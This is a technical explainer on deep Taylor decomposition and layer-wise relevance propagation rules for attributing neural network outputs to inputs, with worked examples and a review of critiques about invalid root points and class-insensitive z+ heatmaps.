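Montavon and colleagues derive the method on a network with one hidden layer. Hidden neuron $j$ computes $a_j = \max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j)$ with a bias of zero or below, and the output is the sum of the hidden neurons, $f = \sum_j a_j$. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Set the relevance of the output neuron to its value, $R_f = f$.
2. Treat $R_f$ as a function of the hidden activations and expand it at a root. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only if all of them are zero. Expanding there gives $R_j = a_j$.
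3. Treat each $R_j$ as a function of the inputs. This function is the ReLU neuron itself. Expand it at a root point $\tilde x^{(j)}$ chosen for that neuron alone, so that input $i$ receives $R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i^{(j)})$.
4. Add up what each input receives from all the hidden neurons, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$.

In a deeper network, the last two steps repeat at every layer. If each expansion conserves the relevance it divides, the input attributions sum to the output. If no expansion produces a negative share, the heatmap has no negative values.

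To find a root for an active neuron, start at the data point and move along a search direction $v$, to $\tilde x = x + t v$. The neuron reaches zero where $\sum_i \tilde x_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$, which gives $t = -a_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. Multiplying each displacement, $-t v_i$, by the slope $w_{ij}$ gives the general rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

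The shares add up to 1 for every direction that leads to a root, so the choice of direction affects only how much of the relevance each input receives. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on.

The root lies at the kink of the ReLU, where the derivative does not exist. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016) therefore expands just inside the active region, where the output is almost zero and the slope is still $w_{ij}$.

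### Search directions and the rules they give

Each propagation rule corresponds to a search direction. In the table, $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $w^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise.

| Rule | Search direction $v_i$ | Share proportional to | Intended inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w_{ij}$ | $w_{ij}^2$ | Any real numbers |
| $z^+$ | $x_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, otherwise 0 | $x_i w_{ij}^+$ | ReLU activations |
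| z-box ($z^{\mathcal B}$) | $x_i - l_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, $x_i - h_i$ if $w_{ij} < 0$ | $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$ | Pixels between $l_i \le 0$ and $h_i \ge 0$ |
| LRP-0 | $x_i$ | $x_i w_{ij}$ | Activations in fully connected layers |
| LRP-γ | $(1 + \gamma)\, x_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, otherwise $x_i$ | $x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)$ | ReLU activations in convolutional layers |

The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root, found by moving from the input along the neuron's weight vector until the neuron reaches zero. This root can lie outside the permitted inputs. For example, a neuron with inputs $(3, 0.5)$ and weights $(1, 1)$ has its nearest root at $(1.25, -1.25)$, but a ReLU layer can't produce −1.25. The rule would also attribute 1.75 to each input, although the second contributed only 0.5.

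The $z^+$ rule keeps the root inside the permitted inputs by reducing only the inputs with positive weights. If these all reached zero, only the negative contributions and the bias would be left, so the neuron's output must reach zero by then. The resulting root is not necessarily the nearest permitted one, because finding that would require an optimisation for every neuron. For ReLU activations, the rule is the same as LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

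The z-box rule applies the same idea to pixels. It moves those with positive weights towards the darkest permitted value and those with negative weights towards the brightest.

LRP-0 is the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Its root point is found by shrinking all inputs by the same factor, and is the origin if the bias is zero. LRP-ε adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator of LRP-0. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, this amounts to expanding at $\delta x$ with $\delta = \varepsilon / (a_j + \varepsilon)$. The neuron still has a small output at that point, so it is not quite a root, and the rule loses the corresponding relevance. LRP-γ equals LRP-0 when $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

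### One neuron under each rule

Take a neuron with inputs $(2, 1)$, weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias. Its output is $4 - 1 = 3$. Under the $w^2$ rule, the search direction is $(2, -1)$ and the sum of squared weights is 5, so the root is $\frac{3}{5}$ of that direction away, at $(2 - 1.2,\ 1 + 0.6) = (0.8, 1.6)$. Multiplying the displacements, 1.2 and −0.6, by the weights gives 2.4 and 0.6. The other rules work in the same way:

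| Rule | Search direction | Expansion point | Distance from data | Attributions to $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.34 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| $z^+$ | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1.50 | 3, 0 |
| z-box, range 0 to 4 | (2, −3) | (1.14, 2.29) | 1.55 | 1.71, 1.29 |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 4, −1 |
| LRP-γ, $\gamma = 1$ | (4, 1) | (0.29, 0.57) | 1.77 | 3.43, −0.43 |
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 1$ | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.68 | 3, −0.75 |

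Every pair of attributions sums to 3 except the pair for LRP-ε, which sums to 2.25. The neuron outputs 0.75 at that expansion point, and this is the amount lost. (Users normally choose a much smaller $\varepsilon$.)

The sign of the attribution to $x_2$ depends on which way the search moves it. LRP-0, LRP-γ and LRP-ε reduce $x_2$ towards zero, which would raise the output, so $x_2$ gets a negative attribution. The $w^2$ and z-box rules increase $x_2$, which would lower the output, so $x_2$ gets a positive attribution for being only 1. The $z^+$ rule leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so its attribution is zero.

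LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a popular setting for image classifiers, assigns relevances of 6 and −3. The matching expansion point would be $(-1, -2)$, which no ReLU layer can produce. Samek and colleagues list LRP-αβ as having no DTD interpretation except when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

A second hidden neuron with weights $(-1, 3)$ on the same inputs outputs $-2 + 3 = 1$, which raises the network's output to $3 + 1 = 4$. The $z^+$ rule assigns the new neuron's output entirely to $x_2$, so the relevance totals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 1. The $w^2$ rule assigns 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$, for totals of 2.5 and 1.5. LRP-0 assigns −2 and 3, for totals of 2 and 2, the same as gradient×input.

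Under $z^+$, the original neuron's root is $(0.5, 1)$, where the new neuron outputs 2.5, and the new neuron's root is $(2, 0.67)$. The heatmap therefore does not compare the input with a single reference input, unlike a Taylor expansion of the whole network.

### Relevance in deeper networks

With one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation. In a deeper network, relevance also depends on how the layers above use that activation. For instance, an edge detector near the input may be equally active on the target digit and the distractor, but only the target digit's edges should receive relevance. To expand a neuron's relevance, we need to write it as a function of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues call this function a relevance model and propose two versions.

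**The min-max model** is a small trained network that predicts the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron:

$$\hat R_k = \sum_j \max\Bigl(0, \sum_i x_i u_{ij} + \theta_j\Bigr), \qquad \theta_j = \min\Bigl(0, \sum_l R_l u_{lj} + d_j\Bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ are the activations in the layer below and $R_l$ the relevances in the layer above. Training adjusts the weights $u$ and the constants $d$ to minimise the squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and $R_k$. The term $\theta_j$ acts as a bias that switches a unit off when nothing relevant in the layer above matches the feature that unit detects. Since $\theta_j$ is never positive, the model has the same form as the one-layer network, and the same rules apply if we treat $\theta_j$ as fixed. The attributions add up to the output only as closely as $\hat R_k$ matches $R_k$. Training such models for every neuron of a large network would take a lot of computation.

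**The training-free model** assumes that relevance is activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. Moving the constant inside the ReLU gives

$$R_k = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_i x_i\, w_{ik} c_k + b_k c_k\Bigr).$$

This is another ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by $c_k$. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the general rule, so it cancels and its value is not needed.

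The assumption also has to hold one layer further down. Applying $z^+$ and taking the activation $x_i$ out of the sum gives

$$R_i = x_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_k \frac{w_{ik}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'k}^+}\, R_k .$$

This has the required form, but $c_i$ is not constant, because $x_i$ appears in the denominators and affects $R_k$. Montavon and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak, since $x_i$ is only one of many terms in these sums. Their derivation requires the $z^+$ rule in every layer except the lowest, where the $w^2$ or z-box rule can replace it. Samek and colleagues make a similar argument for LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ.

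The argument is less convincing for neurons with few inputs. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ from two hidden activations, 3 and 1, and has a relevance of 2. The $z^+$ rule gives all of it to $x_1$, so $c_1 = \frac{2}{3}$. If $x_1$ fell to 1, its relevance would fall to 0, but holding $c_1$ constant would give $\frac{2}{3}$.

When the training-free method works as intended, its explanations change gradually with the input. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues show this with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, whose gradient×input attributions jump where $x_1 = x_2$. They build the function from three hidden neurons that compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and add half of each output. At $(3, 2.9)$, the neurons' relevances are 0.05, 0 and 2.95, and the $z^+$ rule gives 1.55 to $x_1$ and 1.45 to $x_2$. At $(2.9, 3)$, the values for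 $x_1$ and $x_2$ swap.

The computation takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass. For each layer, a program replaces the weights with their positive parts and runs the layer forwards to get the denominators. It then divides the relevances by these denominators, runs the result backwards through the same positive weights, and multiplies by the activations.

### Pooling and gates

Networks also contain layers that are not weighted sums. A pooling layer combines a group of activations into one value, for example their maximum. The original LRP gives all the relevance to the largest activation in the group. Montavon and colleagues instead divide it in proportion to the activations, so activations of 3 and 2.9 receive 51% and 49% of the relevance. They derive this rule by writing the pooled value as the sum of the activations times a ratio, which they treat as constant.

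Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences such as text, multiply a signal by a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, or splitting it in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues derive the signal-only rule from DTD. The product is $\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal. The nearest root sets $z_s$ to zero and leaves $z_g$ unchanged, so the gate gets no relevance.

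The expansion is only approximate if the signal goes through tanh. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8 after tanh, the product is 0.4, but the first-order term is 0.55 because tanh flattens out. The signal-only rule passes on the 0.4 and ignores the difference. It also assigns no relevance to the gate, which may matter if the gate's inputs decided the outcome. Still, Samek and colleagues report that the rule clearly outperformed the alternatives on standard LSTMs, in both simulations and language tasks.

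### What happens to the biases

The DTD rules assign no relevance to a negative bias, which instead reduces the relevance of the inputs. With a bias of −1, the example neuron's output falls from 3 to 2. The $z^+$ root moves to $(1, 1)$, and the relevance of $x_1$ also falls from 3 to 2. The attributions still sum to the output.

If a neuron has a large positive bias, the search may not find a root. With a bias of 2, the neuron outputs 5, and it still outputs 1 when $x_1$ is zero. Montavon and colleagues treat positive biases as extra neurons that can receive relevance, which adds $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator. In the example, $x_1$ gets $\frac{4}{6}$ of the 5, which is 3.33, and the bias gets the other 1.67. The bias's share never reaches the inputs, so the heatmap sums to less than the output. Their tutorial recommends keeping biases at zero or below during training, but this doesn't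 help when explaining an existing network.

Samek and colleagues include biases of either sign as extra inputs in LRP-0 and LRP-ε. With a bias of −1, LRP-0 gives 4 to $x_1$, −1 to $x_2$ and −1 to the bias. The attributions to the actual inputs sum to 3, although the output is 2. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives 2.67 to $x_1$ and −0.67 to $x_2$, which sum to the output.

Researchers still disagree about how to treat biases. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) describes the root point and the redistribution of the bias as the two core design choices in DTD. Some methods it surveys spread the bias evenly over the inputs, while others leave it out. The paper's own method, which separates the contributions of cameras, radar and laser scanners in self-driving cars, tracks the bias as a separate component.

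### Results on digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on the digit detector with one hidden layer. Nearest-root expansion of that whole network had lost much of the output. The $w^2$ and z-box rules conserved the output exactly and produced no negative attributions. The algebra guarantees both properties for this network, so the result confirms the derivation but does not show that the relevance went to the right pixels.

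The $w^2$ heatmaps resembled the nearest-root heatmaps but were blurred and did not line up well with the strokes, because each neuron distributes its relevance according to its weights, regardless of the pixel values. The z-box heatmaps were also blurred, but they followed the digits closely. Under z-box, a black pixel with a positive weight is already at its lower limit and gets no relevance, while one with a negative weight gets relevance for not being white.

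The next experiment used a network with two layers of 400 ReLU neurons, in which the first layer's outputs were summed in groups of four before being passed to the second. Unlike sensitivity analysis and nearest-root expansion, DTD gave complete heatmaps, similar to those for the shallower network. It used the $z^+$ rule in the upper layer and the z-box rule at the pixels. The trained and training-free relevance models performed about equally well by eye, so the extra training brought no visible benefit. The trained model also conserved the output only approximately, whereas the training-free model conserved it exactly.

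For photographs, they used CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which other researchers had trained on the ImageNet competition data (ILSVRC). They applied z-box to the first convolutional layer and $z^+$ to all the others, and skipped the normalisation layers. In most of the eight main examples, the heatmaps covered the whole object, while sensitivity analysis put most of its relevance on a few pixels. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matches and both frogs in another picture. They were less successful for sheep against a background of the same colour and a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background.

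GoogLeNet, the more accurate classifier, had more relevance on the objects than CaffeNet. Both models' heatmaps also showed a grid pattern caused by the spacing of the filters in the first layer, which is 4 pixels in CaffeNet and 2 in GoogLeNet. The tutorial suggests reducing such patterns by shifting the image a few pixels in several directions, explaining each copy, and averaging the heatmaps after shifting them back.

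A few photographs judged by eye are weak evidence that DTD works on large networks. The tutorial adds a perturbation test, but illustrates it on only one network, a digit classifier. Removing 4-by-4 patches in the order given by DTD lowered the classifier's output faster than removing them in the order given by sensitivity analysis or gradient×input.

DTD heatmaps looked similar on every network without any tuning, whereas the best settings for the older LRP rules varied. LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, but its heatmaps were too sparse on GoogLeNet and had a lot of negative relevance on the digits. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper, showed less of the grid pattern and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not explain these advantages and left them to future work.

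### Different rules in different layers

Later users stopped applying one rule to nearly the whole network and mixed rules instead. For typical image classifiers, Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, and z-box or $w^2$ at the input. They base this on the 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and on 2020 work by Kohlbrenner and colleagues.

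The main reason is that positive and negative contributions to a neuron often nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 100 and −99 to a neuron with an output and relevance of 1:

| Rule | Input contributing 100 | Input contributing −99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-γ, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
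| $z^+$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into two large amounts of opposite sign. Over many layers this produces noisy heatmaps, for the same reason that gradient×input does. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) therefore describes LRP-0 as a rule for the upper layers. Those layers are only a few nonlinear steps from the output, so less noise accumulates, and the rule keeps the evidence against a class.

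LRP-ε reduces the problem because it removes the largest fraction of relevance from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. Samek and colleagues found that LRP-ε works well in the fully connected layers near the output and in the highest convolutional layers. They attribute the improvement to the expansion point, which is closer to the data than the origin is.

Separating the positive and negative effects of individual pixels is often impractical in the lower convolutional layers. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ favour positive contributions, which tends to give neighbouring pixels a shared, smoother attribution but less detail about evidence against the class. The $z^+$ rule gives no detail about such evidence, and it credits an input for a positive contribution even if another input cancels it. Samek and colleagues say that using $z^+$ throughout a typical image classifier produces heatmaps that are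 not selective enough.

The $z^+$ and LRP-γ rules assume non-negative inputs, but values at the input layer, such as normalised pixels, can be negative. The $w^2$ and z-box rules don't need this assumption. Some users instead apply a flat rule to the lowest layers, dividing each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. This shows which area of the image mattered, but at a lower resolution.

Published mixtures of rules vary. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses explanations to detect classifiers that rely on flaws in their training data. It applies LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and z-box near the input. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed LRP-0 for the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutional ones as a "best practice", and an extended version adds the flat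 rule at the bottom of the network.

Mixing rules does not always help. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes to compare single rules with mixtures of LRP-ε in the upper layers and $z^+$ in the rest. Samek and colleagues report that using $z^+$ in every layer worked best. They also recommend it as the first rule to try on any unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameters to tune.

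Other rules did better in a more recent test on graph networks. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) used artificial graphs in which the relevant nodes were known. When these nodes formed a structure such as a hub or a pathway, LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked a relevant node first and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the relevant nodes. LRP-αβ and $z^+$ did worse, even though the networks classified these graphs perfectly. When the signal was very sparse, every rule did badly, ranking a relevant node first only 27% to 33% of the time. This may be partly because the networks were only about 80% accurate on the sparse task.

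*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) concluded that no single rule suits every model and dataset. The usual advice is to try several combinations of rules and keep the one that scores best on a test such as pixel-flipping. The derivation then narrows the candidate rules, but the final choice depends on the test score. That score is therefore not independent evidence for the explanation, and the chosen combination needs checking on other data or with a different test.

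## Checking whether the layer-wise root points are valid

Deep Taylor decomposition derives its rules by treating each layer-wise expansion as exact. In a ReLU network, this requires the function being expanded to be linear between the root point and the data. Sixt and Landgraf concluded that the rules do not ensure this in deep networks, and that the theory is loose enough to justify almost any explanation.

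### Where the root points have to lie

Sixt and Landgraf argue that expanding layer by layer cannot make the permitted region for a root point larger than the linear region of the network itself, because a hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it. Their proof starts at the top, where the relevance is the network's output and so has the same linear regions. Each step down composes the relevance with another ReLU layer, which can add boundaries but not remove them. DTD is therefore restricted to the same small linear regions as an expansion of the whole network.

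An attribution can conserve the output without being a first-order Taylor term. For example, a network can compute $\min(x, 1)$ for $x \ge 0$ with two hidden neurons, $a_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $a_2 = \max(0, x - 1)$, and the output $\max(0, a_1 - a_2)$. At $x = 2$ the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 1. The $z^+$ rule passes all the relevance to $a_1$ and then to $x$, with a root point at $x = 0$. The training-free method assumes that the relevance of $a_1$ is a constant times its activation, here $\frac{1}{2} a_1$. But if we recompute that relevance for other inputs, it is $\min(x, 1)$, whose slope is 0 around the data point and 1 just above the root. Multiplying these slopes by the displacement of 2 gives first-order terms of 0 and 2, neither of which matches the attribution of 1.

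Sixt and Landgraf point out that the term assumed to be constant can only be constant while the root point stays in the same linear region as the data, and that the method does not ensure this.

Sixt and Landgraf's condition is too strict for a single neuron. One example is a network that adds the outputs of $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$, which are 3 and 1 at $(2, 1)$. The $z^+$ root of the first neuron is $(0.5, 1)$, where the second neuron is off. The network's gradient differs between the two points, but the expansion of the first neuron is still exact because its relevance doesn't depend on the second. For networks with one hidden layer, Sixt and Landgraf accept any root point on the neuron's active side. Their condition makes sense for all the relevances in a layer together. In deeper networks, switching off one neuron can also change which neurons are active in later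 layers, and so alter the relevance of the others.

### Fixed root points and moving root points

Even if every root point is valid, the explanation depends on how the root points change with the input. Let $a_k$ be an activation and $\tilde a_k^{(j)}$ its value at the root point for neuron $j$ in the layer above. The relevance of neuron $k$ is a sum of slopes times displacements:

$$R_k = \sum_j g_{jk}\,\bigl(a_k - \tilde a_k^{(j)}\bigr),$$

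where $g_{jk}$ is the slope of neuron $j$'s relevance with respect to $a_k$. To continue to the layer below, DTD has to differentiate $R_k$. The slopes are constant within a linear region, so only the displacements contribute:

$$\frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j g_{jk}\left(\delta_{ik} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_k^{(j)}}{\partial a_i}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise.

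If the root points are locally constant, the last derivative is zero. What remains is ordinary backpropagation, and repeating it down to the input gives

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. With $\tilde x = 0$ and $R(0) = 0$, this is gradient×input. Root points may jump from one linear region to the next, and Sixt and Landgraf consider one fixed root per region a sensible choice, because a user would have to search each region only once. But the explanation then inherits the jumps of the gradient, and DTD's developers wanted something more stable than the gradient.

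The formula uses a single root point for the input layer. If each first-layer neuron has its own fixed root point, the attributions can differ from gradient×input, but each attribution still changes with its own input at the rate given by the gradient.

If the root points change with the input, their derivatives appear in the formula. DTD restricts where a root point may lie but not how fast it changes with the input, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can obtain any explanation by choosing suitable derivatives.

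For example, suppose two hidden neurons copy the positive inputs, $a_1 = x_1$ and $a_2 = x_2$, and the output is $a_1 + a_2$. At $(2, 1)$ the output is 3, and the obvious attributions are 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. A fixed root point at the origin gives these values. Now suppose the root point is $(a_1 - 2a_2,\ 2a_2 - a_1)$. Its coordinates always sum to zero, so it is always a root, and at this data point it is still the origin. The hidden relevances are still 2 and 1, but as functions they are now $R_1 = 2a_2$ and $R_2 = a_1 - a_2$. Expanding $R_1$ at $(2, 0)$ attributes 2 to $x_2$, and expanding $R_2$ at $(1, 1)$ attributes 1 to $x_1$. The attributions are now the wrong way round, although every expansion is exact and the total is still 3.

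Requiring root points to have non-negative activations would rule out this example, since the origin is the only such root of $a_1 + a_2$, but DTD only recommends that restriction. Someone who uses a standard rule also cannot choose the derivatives, because the rule fixes the search direction. The objection is that the theory gives no reason to trust that rule over a different one, since it would justify either equally well. Sixt and Landgraf also note that DTD has no uniqueness result like the one for the Shapley value.

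Smooth activation functions such as softplus remove the boundaries between linear regions, so a root point could lie anywhere. But the slopes $g_{jk}$ then vary with the input, and differentiating them at each layer produces a higher-order derivative, so a network with $n$ layers involves derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say that nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave. The same terms appear in transformers and LSTMs, which are not piecewise linear either.

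### The test on a random network

Sixt and Landgraf also checked root points numerically. They built an untrained network with three ReLU layers, ten dimensions throughout, random weights, and biases of zero or below. Their attributions agreed with those from Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, to within $10^{-8}$. They then drew 1,000 random inputs with outputs above 0.1 and compared the network's gradient at each input with its gradient at the root points.

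For every rule tested (LRP-0, LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$, $w^2$ and $z^+$), some root points had a different gradient from the input, so not all of them lay in the right region. For LRP-γ, 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. At 13.85% of them, the network's output was also exactly the same as at the input, so moving there removed none of the output that the root point was supposed to explain.

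Sixt and Landgraf set out to prove only that the rules don't guarantee valid root points, and a counterexample from an untrained network is enough for that. It doesn't show how often the root points of a trained image classifier are invalid, because training changes the linear regions and real images are not random vectors. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, since these can have many more linear regions, but they did not run this test on one.

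Even for this small network, 38.70% is only a rough guide to the share of valid root points. Two points can have the same gradient without being in the same region, so comparing gradients may miss some failures. It may also count failures that don't matter, as with the neuron whose expansion stayed exact when another neuron switched off. The published pseudocode also searches for a different point from DTD's root unless a neuron's relevance equals its activation. The search moves until the neuron's weighted sum has fallen by its relevance, but DTD's root is where the sum has fallen by its activation.

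### Why z⁺ heatmaps hardly depend on the class

Invalid root points matter more because the heatmaps can also fail to reflect the network's decision. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) reported that LRP explanations do not discriminate between classes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that $z^+$ heatmaps hardly change when one explains a different class, and traced the problem to the algebra of the $z^+$ rule.

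Passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix. Each column contains the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. Under the $z^+$ rule, all entries are non-negative and each column sums to 1. Passing relevance through the whole network multiplies it by the product of all the layers' matrices.

Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

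The two neurons at the top stand for the classes "cat" and "dog". Starting with a relevance of 1 at either of them gives these heatmaps:

| Layers | Heatmap for "cat" | Heatmap for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |
| 8 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 |

Each additional layer replaces the product's columns with weighted averages of those columns, so they can only move closer together. In this example, each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The class then affects only the overall scale of the heatmap, which users usually normalise away.

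Sixt and colleagues prove this for infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, if the limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In their simulations, the matrix products converged exponentially fast.

Negative entries can prevent convergence. For example, LRP-0 allows a matrix with columns $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and applying it over two layers gives columns $(5, -4)$ and $(-4, 5)$. The classes stay distinct, but the entries grow and increasingly cancel each other.

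They tested the prediction on a six-layer network and two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images per network. They explained the correct class and a random class, and compared the heatmaps with a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Methods whose matrix products converge scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, they used $z^+$ to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph on VGG-16. After they rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371.

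A more direct test replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random vectors. If the matrix product has nearly converged, two different random vectors point in the same direction at the bottom, with a cosine similarity of 1. All the methods analysed except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for $z^+$ was above 0.999999.

LRP-αβ converged at its popular setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, although this setting produces negative relevance. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ it converged less strongly on VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's success to a step that lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed that step, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

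Convolutional layers slow the convergence because each neuron passes relevance only to nearby positions. The channels at one position can lose their information about the class while the coarse distribution of relevance across the image remains.

### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Results on CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes, seem to contradict these findings. The $z^+$ rule was particularly good at placing relevance on the objects that matter for each question, which the benchmark marks with a mask. In the 2022 journal version, Arras, Osman and Samek suggested that the convergence might dominate only in very deep networks. The result for the six-layer network is evidence against this, but that network has a different architecture.

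Sixt and Landgraf therefore repeated the experiment. They trained the same type of network, a relation network, to 93.47% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for Arras and colleagues. They computed $z^+$ heatmaps for 1,000 cases under three conditions: the correct answer, an incorrect answer from the same category (such as another shape), and the correct answer to a different question about the same image.

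Changing the answer left the heatmaps looking the same, while changing the question moved the relevance to other objects. Most pixels changed little in either case, but about ten times as many changed by nearly the full range when the question changed as when the answer did.

A relation network's architecture can make a heatmap depend on the question but not on the answer being explained. The network divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of positions, and attaches an encoding of the question to every pair before processing them further. The question therefore changes the activations, and the $z^+$ shares depend on the activations. As a result, positions that match the question receive more relevance whichever answer one explains.

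The benchmark can't detect this problem because its masks also depend on the question and not on the explained answer. Good agreement with the masks is evidence that the heatmaps find the relevant objects, but not that they explain why the network answered "sphere" rather than "cube". Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" where the network used to answer "cube", the heatmap would not show the change.

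However, changing the answer is a weaker test on CLEVR than on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" may lie in the same object, so a correct heatmap of positive evidence could look similar for both answers. Correct heatmaps for the cat and the dog should differ because the animals are in different places.

### Using the rules without the theorem

The best defence of the rules is that they don't need Taylor's theorem. LRP is older than DTD, and most users choose rules by their results. In the $\min(x, 1)$ network, the $z^+$ attribution of 1 is right if we measure the change from zero, because the output rises from 0 to 1 and $x$ is the only input. The rule's slope of $\frac{1}{2}$ is the average slope between the root and the data, which integrated gradients would also use. Restricting the root to the data's linear region would give $x$ an attribution of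 0. An invalid root point can thus produce a better explanation than a valid one, but we then need a reason other than the Taylor expansion to trust the explanation.

Mixed rules are the usual remedy for class insensitivity. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that their mixture, which uses LRP-0 only in the fully connected layers, restored the dependence on the class. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that randomising the weights of VGG-16 changes the heatmaps of such mixtures, but found that the changes mostly rescale the heatmap locally, because the convolutional layers still converge. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the layers above it can make each cell of an 8-by-8 grid brighter or darker but can't change the detail within a cell. On ResNet-50, where the last convolutional layers mix information across almost the whole image, the mixture did not solve the problem.

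An 8-by-8 grid can distinguish a cat on the left from a dog on the right, but it is too coarse to show that a network used the ears for one class and the fur for the other. The fine detail in the heatmap may suggest that it did, but that detail comes from the lower layers and would be much the same for any class.

Gu and colleagues instead proposed subtracting a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the explained class. The difference depends on the class, but Sixt and colleagues object that the convergence remains. If the two heatmaps are almost identical, the method relies on the small difference between them.

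Some applications may not need class sensitivity. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and the image contains little conflicting evidence. They also explain that researchers overlooked the problem because the standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture, so a heatmap that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Montavon and colleagues did warn in their 2017 tutorial, in a passage Sixt and Landgraf quote, that networks should use few fully connected layers so that the relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

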